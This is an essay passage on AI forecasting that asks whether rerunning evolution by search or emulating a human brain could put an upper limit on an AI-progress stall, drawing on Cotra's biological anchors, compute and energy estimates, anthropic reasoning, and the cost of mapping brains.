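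Fusion also had such a record. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, tokamaks, the ring-shaped reactors that hold hot fuel in a magnetic field, improved by a factor of thousands on the standard measure of how close they were to producing net energy. Then their progress nearly stopped for more than two decades, because the next step required ITER, a machine so large that 35 countries had to share the cost and so complicated that it is many years late. Researchers knew from the Sun that fusion works, and they knew what to build next, but they still had to wait for the machine to be finished.

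## Rerunning evolution or copying the brain

If AI stalled and nobody knew what was missing, developers would still have two plans that need no new theory of intelligence. They could run a search as large as evolution's and hope it found intelligence again, or they could copy a human brain in enough detail that the copy worked. If either plan were certain to succeed by some date, no stall could last beyond that date, and the long tails of the waiting-time models would end there.

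### Evolution as an upper bound

David Chalmers argues from evolution as well as from emulation. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. If evolution could do that, he argues, people probably can too, and they will probably produce human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made similar arguments since 1976, using flight as a comparison.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success shows that the problem can't be terribly difficult, so engineers, who can think ahead, should be able to solve it. This version depends on an independent reason for optimism about engineers, and a strong enough reason would make the evidence from evolution almost unnecessary.

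The other, more concrete version uses a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection by making random variations on a design, testing them and keeping the best. A computer that ran one on evolution's scale might get evolution's results without anyone understanding how the winning design worked. Researchers can at least estimate how much computing that would take.

### Cotra's anchors

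The best-known estimate comes from a report on when human-level AI would arrive, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2020 from Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treated the brain as a proof of concept and asked how much computation it took to "train" it. She gave six possible answers, called biological anchors, and weighted each.

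The table also shows how many years it would take to reach each anchor from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the largest training run grew fivefold or twofold every year.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Years at fivefold growth | Years at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 | 4 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 8 | 18 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 9 | 21 |
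| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 11 | 26 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 15 | 34 |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 20 | 47 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six numbers are much too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It ranges from about a second to about 30 years. Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in her report.

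For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so 10⁴¹ FLOP works out to roughly 3,000 FLOP per second per animal.

Cotra turned the anchors into dates by assuming that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two or three years, and that spending on one training run could rise to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

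She saw the method as giving a soft upper bound, because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach and somebody might find a more efficient one first. But if progress stalled because bigger networks had stopped getting better, most of the anchors would be much weaker evidence. The three for brain-sized networks assume that developers can reach transformative AI by training a big enough network with the methods of 2020, and a stall would put that in doubt. The evolution anchor is the relevant one here because it assumes only that a large enough search works.

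### Twenty years, or forty-seven

From Grok 4 to the evolution anchor is a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴. If the largest training run grows by a factor $g$ every year, the time needed is

$$\frac{\ln(2 \times 10^{14})}{\ln g} \approx 20\ \text{years for } g = 5, \quad 47\ \text{years for } g = 2.$$

Counting from 2026, that means the late 2040s or the mid-2070s. Either date would put a useful limit on how long a stall could last if the growth were reliable.

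Fivefold annual growth can't last that long. Grok 4's training would use about 62 gigawatt-hours on B200 chips running at their rated speed. If that grew fivefold every year, a single run would need a year of the world's electricity after about eight years. It would take about eleven years if chips kept doubling their efficiency every 18 months, as they roughly have since the Titan X. Running the full 10⁴¹ FLOP on B200s would use as much electricity as the world now generates in 400 million years.

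Twofold growth would take less electricity at first, but the Landauer limit would eventually constrain it. A B200 uses about 150 million times that limit per operation, if each operation erases at least one bit. That leaves room for 27 doublings of efficiency, or about 41 years of improvement at the recent rate. Even chips that worked exactly at the limit would need almost three years of the world's present electricity to do 10⁴¹ operations. So the 47-year schedule requires either nearly perfect hardware and a vast supply of power, or reversible computing, which nobody has made practical.

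Cotra allowed that better algorithms might lower the evolution anchor to about 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100. That would shorten the wait to 13 years at fivefold annual growth, or 31 at twofold, and cut the electricity needed on B200s to about 4,000 years of world generation. But in a stall, better algorithms have stopped appearing, so it would be odd to count on them.

Money is another difficulty. Training runs have grown quickly because each bigger model was better than the last and investors expected the next to be better still. That reason would disappear if progress stalled. Someone would have to keep paying for exponential growth through decades of disappointing results to attempt a search that might not work.

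### What evolution's bill leaves out

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP could also be wrong. Shulman and Bostrom made their own estimate by counting neurons instead of animals. They estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, raised the total to 10²⁵ to include other animals, and calculated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of their activity in one year. They got between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail each neuron needs, though their own inputs give a low end of about 10³⁴. A year at 10³⁴ FLOP/s comes to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, slightly above Cotra's figure, and a year at 10⁴⁴ is ten billion times more. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the long-running trend of computers getting exponentially cheaper, would not be enough.

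In their draft report *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to bound the number using the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. Their upper bound was 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP if energy is converted to computation at the efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a whole human body. The result is hard to reproduce. At the brain's 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a billion years of all the sunlight that reaches Earth would come to more than 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so their model must leave out nearly all of that energy.

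Engineers could probably evolve intelligence with far less computation than it would take to simulate all of evolution. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of its selection acted on other things, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always killed their carriers keep occurring. In a dangerous environment, most animals die too young to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to narrow that range.

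None of these totals include the computation needed to simulate the environment the animals evolved in. Ahuja and Schmidt began with this objection, which they credit to Nuño Sempere, but had trouble making progress on it. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the molecules, it would take far too much computation to be feasible. Robots could use the real world instead, as evolution did, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating the important steps might then take millions of years. They expect a much simpler artificial environment to work better than a copy of nature, perhaps one made up of increasingly difficult tests of reasoning.

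That is plausible, but somebody would have to design those tests. A genetic algorithm improves whatever its tests reward, and developers whose progress had stalled might have no tests that reward general intelligence without also rewarding some shortcut. Rerunning evolution may therefore require some theory after all.

### Whether evolution got lucky

The approach assumes that a second run of evolution would probably succeed, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence is poor evidence for this. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the people on those planets will find that evolution produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

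Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so finding yourself there makes the probability of heads 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at the room number, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves the odds even.

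The self-indication assumption implies that we should be practically certain that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us. Many people doubt a conclusion this strong. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us has to be certain that it does.

Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence isn't evidence that intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so the evidence has to come from evolutionary developments that weren't needed to produce us. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, can bend a wire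 into a hook to get food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Selection effects would have hidden any amount of luck in our own ancestry, but they can't explain why similar abilities appeared in other branches.

So getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's probably isn't very hard. The steps before and after may still be hard. Neurons may have evolved only once, and all these animals inherited them. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though this might be because the first species to get there takes over the planet and prevents a second. The octopus's or the crow's way of thinking might also suit what the animal does but be impossible to develop into anything like ours.

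Timing provides another clue. Suppose that intelligence requires $n$ very unlikely steps in a fixed order. Among the few planets that complete them all within their habitable lifetime $T$, the share that finish by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

The Earth is 4.54 billion years old and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. If intelligence took seven hard steps to evolve, about a fifth of the planets where it evolved would have reached it as early as ours did, so our timing would not be surprising. With a hundred steps, the fraction would be about one in 2.6 billion. Our timing is therefore evidence against a long series of lucky accidents, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

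It is still possible that evolution had to pass a few hard steps, each of which could be arbitrarily unlikely. The physicist Brandon Carter thought that the timing of humans' appearance supports this. There is no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared early in the Earth's history. They appeared late, so it is probably much longer, and most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves.

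Even if human-level intelligence evolved by luck, the brain still proves that it is possible, but luck would increase the compute needed to find it by rerunning evolution. If one Earth in a thousand produces human-level intelligence, a reliable search requires about 10⁴⁴ FLOP, which adds four years if compute grows fivefold a year, or ten if it doubles. If the figure is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no search on this scale will succeed. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes the extreme case much less likely, particularly for engineers who start with artificial neurons that already work.

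### Yudkowsky's objection, and how the anchors did

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects all such estimates in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary debates with other forecasters. He accepts the existence argument. He writes that AGI will arrive eventually, since "the problem must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it", but he denies that biology can show when.

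Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and machines use resources in completely different ways. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing amounts of computation is just as silly, and that people fail to notice only because they know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy. The date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires, but forecasters have good graphs only for the available hardware.

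Yudkowsky also holds that the figure for evolution, which he remembers as about 10⁴³, was always bound to be too high. Rerunning evolution was appealing because it "didn't require having any idea whatsoever of what you were doing". Knowledge rarely decreases, so researchers were likely to find a method that needed less computation, and they did. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error instead of trying changes at random. By his rough estimate, it reduced the computation needed for general intelligence by ten orders of magnitude from evolution's figure, towards that of running a single brain.

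In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's side objects that if the estimate is predictably too high, it is an upper bound and therefore informative. Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice to that", but he separates his claim that the method reveals very little about dates from his belief that AGI will come sooner than Cotra expects. He also doubted that the method would work, however much computing power was used. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far above GPT-3, perhaps around the level he expected of GPT-4.

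Models have since gone far beyond that, though with the help of reinforcement learning. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute and judged that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up better than those of her critics. Progress had come from more computing power and from steady improvements that researchers could express as a multiple of it. No paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred. But Cotra's median date now looked about twenty years too late.

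Alexander attributes the mistake mostly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Computing power also grew 3.6 times a year, so effective computation grew 10.7 times a year. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6 times a year. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's version, it gave a date of 2030.

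Alexander takes this as a good sign for forecasting, since correcting one or two inputs would have made the model remarkably accurate. It is less encouraging for limiting how long a stall could last, because the input that moved the answer by twenty years was the rate of progress in algorithms, which a stall would change. Algorithms improved faster in the 2020s than Cotra expected, so AI reached each level early. A stall would make her dates later, and the model provides no estimate of how much later. Alexander's figure of 3.6-fold growth a year is also lower than the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports for the largest training runs. At his rate, reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 26 years instead of 20.

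Yudkowsky's criticism is less damaging to the evolution anchor than to the others, at least if AI progress stalls. He mocks evolution's total compute as the amount needed by people who have no idea how to build a mind, but people in a long stall might be in roughly that position. His point about knowledge still applies to them, because they would know about gradient descent and everything else discovered since 1956, and would try many methods that need less compute before using as much as evolution did.

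### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation avoids the search, because engineers would copy a brain that already works without having to know why it works. They would still need a theory of which details matter, but a more modest one than a theory of intelligence.

Copying a brain has four stages: scanning the tissue, mapping its connections, setting the parameters that govern how each cell behaves, and simulating the result. Neuroscientists have made the most progress on mapping. A complete map of the connections in a nervous system is called a connectome.

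| Animal | Neurons | State of the map | Human brain is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm | 302 | Complete, 1986 | 285 million times |
| Fruit fly (adult brain) | 139,255 | Complete, 2024 | 620,000 times |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 2025 | 1,200 times |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 2024 | |

**Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The fruit fly's brain, about the size of a poppy seed, took roughly 7,000 slices. The MICrONS project, published in April 2025, scanned a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and produced about 1.6 petabytes of data. A human brain is about 1.3 million times that volume, so scanning one at the same resolution would produce about 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.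 Newer methods that swell the tissue and use ordinary light microscopes could make scanning cheaper and can label particular molecules.

To map a brain, software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes. For the fly, the corrections took hundreds of scientists and volunteers an estimated 33 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, and probably more because human neurons are much larger than a fly's. The MICrONS map contains over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, but people have checked the full length of only a small share of its fibres. AI is well suited to tracing, and existing AI would still be available if AI progress stalled.

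**Setting parameters.** Attempts to simulate the worm *C. elegans* have fallen short at this step. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, and it has only 302 neurons, yet no simulation reproduces everything a living worm does. An electron microscope shows where two neurons touch, but not how strong the connection is or how it changes when the worm learns. Often it doesn't even show whether the connection excites or inhibits. Neurons also release chemicals that affect distant cells they aren't wired to.

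In 2023 a team at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because of those wireless signals. In 2024 a Chinese group published one of the most complete simulations of the worm. It models 136 of the neurons together with the muscles and a body in fluid, and the virtual worm wriggles towards food. But the group had to tune the connections to make it work, and the model leaves out learning and most of what the animal does.

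Results from the fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole brain from the 2024 connectome, using the same simple equations for every neuron. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from the chemical that the neuron probably releases. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly identified many of the neurons that a real fly uses to extend its mouthparts and feed. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system and filled in the unknown parameters by training the network to detect motion. The model's neurons then behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

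A good map can reveal a lot about how a circuit works when the circuit has one clear job, but nobody can define the job of a whole human brain that clearly. The MICrONS team instead recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons directly while the mouse watched videos, before they cut up the tissue. Doing that for a human brain would mean recording from billions of cells, and present instruments reach only a tiny fraction of them.

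Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model, 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one, and 1,000 to 10,000 times that with one that divides the cell into many compartments. For 86 billion neurons, the totals are about 10¹⁴, 10¹⁷ and 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. In principle, one B200 could do the arithmetic for the simplest model and 46 could do it for the electrically realistic one, while the most detailed would need between 46,000 and 460,000. These counts don't include memory requirements.

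Size alone is no longer the obstacle to copying the brain. In 2024 researchers in Shanghai reported a simulation with 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a person has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. It ran much more slowly than a real brain. The researchers also had to estimate the wiring from MRI scans, which can't show individual cells, so the simulation could have only the human abilities that this estimated wiring could support.

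### Costs and dates

The 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing to emulate a brain, assuming hardware kept improving at its historical rate. The dates were 2019 for a network of simple firing neurons, 2033 for a detailed electrical model, and 2044 for one that includes the cell's chemistry. The 2019 model required 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but at roughly $40,000 a chip, a million dollars now buys about 5.6 × 10¹⁶, or an eighteenth of that. An emulation project could easily afford eighteen times as much, but the missed date shows how much the later dates depend on the hardware trend.

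The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, reassesses the roadmap and separately examines recording brain activity, mapping connections and simulation. They estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm and has fallen to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. A 2023 American government grant provided $33 million to map about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. Scaling that price by volume gives a similar estimate for a human brain, about $4 trillion.

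The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 in 39 years, halving about every five years. If that continued, a map of the human brain would cost $86 billion by about 2060, which a rich government could afford, and under a billion dollars by about 2095. The largest complete map grew from 302 neurons to 139,255 in 38 years, and at that pace a map of 86 billion would be finished around 2107. Each trend rests on only two data points, so either estimate could be decades off. Both estimates cover only the map and leave out the parameters, which have delayed simulation of the worm for 40 years.

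### Which route could end a stall

Evolution makes sense as an upper bound on how much insight is needed to build machine intelligence. If intelligence wasn't a freak accident and can evolve in a simple enough environment, people with unlimited computing could find it by search, however little they understood. Evolution gives an upper bound on time only if computing keeps growing. At the recent rate, that growth would run into the world's electricity supply within about a decade, and at the slower rate it would need chips close to the physical limit. Without enormous efficiency gains, which nobody can promise, rerunning evolution doesn't limit how long progress could stall.

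Emulating the brain is a better candidate than rerunning evolution. Its known obstacles are measurement and cost, and the cost needs to fall by a factor of a hundred or ten thousand, compared with 10¹⁴ for evolution. Medical research pays for much of the work, so funding wouldn't necessarily collapse along with investment in AI. Tim Dettmers doubts that instruments will ever measure a brain at the level of its proteins. He may be right, and that would block emulation if it needs that much detail, but the fly models suggest that some circuits need far less.

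Emulation could also fail and be hard to fix. When a simulated worm doesn't wriggle, biologists can compare it with a real one, cell by cell. But if a simulated human brain produced only noise, the fault might lie in any of a hundred trillion connections or in some process nobody had thought to include. Emulating flies and mice first would help, and each success would make the next estimate more reliable.

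Davidson's central estimate leaves an 83% chance that AGI won't be developed by 2100. If emulation has a 30% chance of working by then, independently of progress in the rest of AI, the chance that neither route succeeds is 58%. The 30% is a guess, and it depends on brain mapping continuing to get cheaper for the rest of the century.
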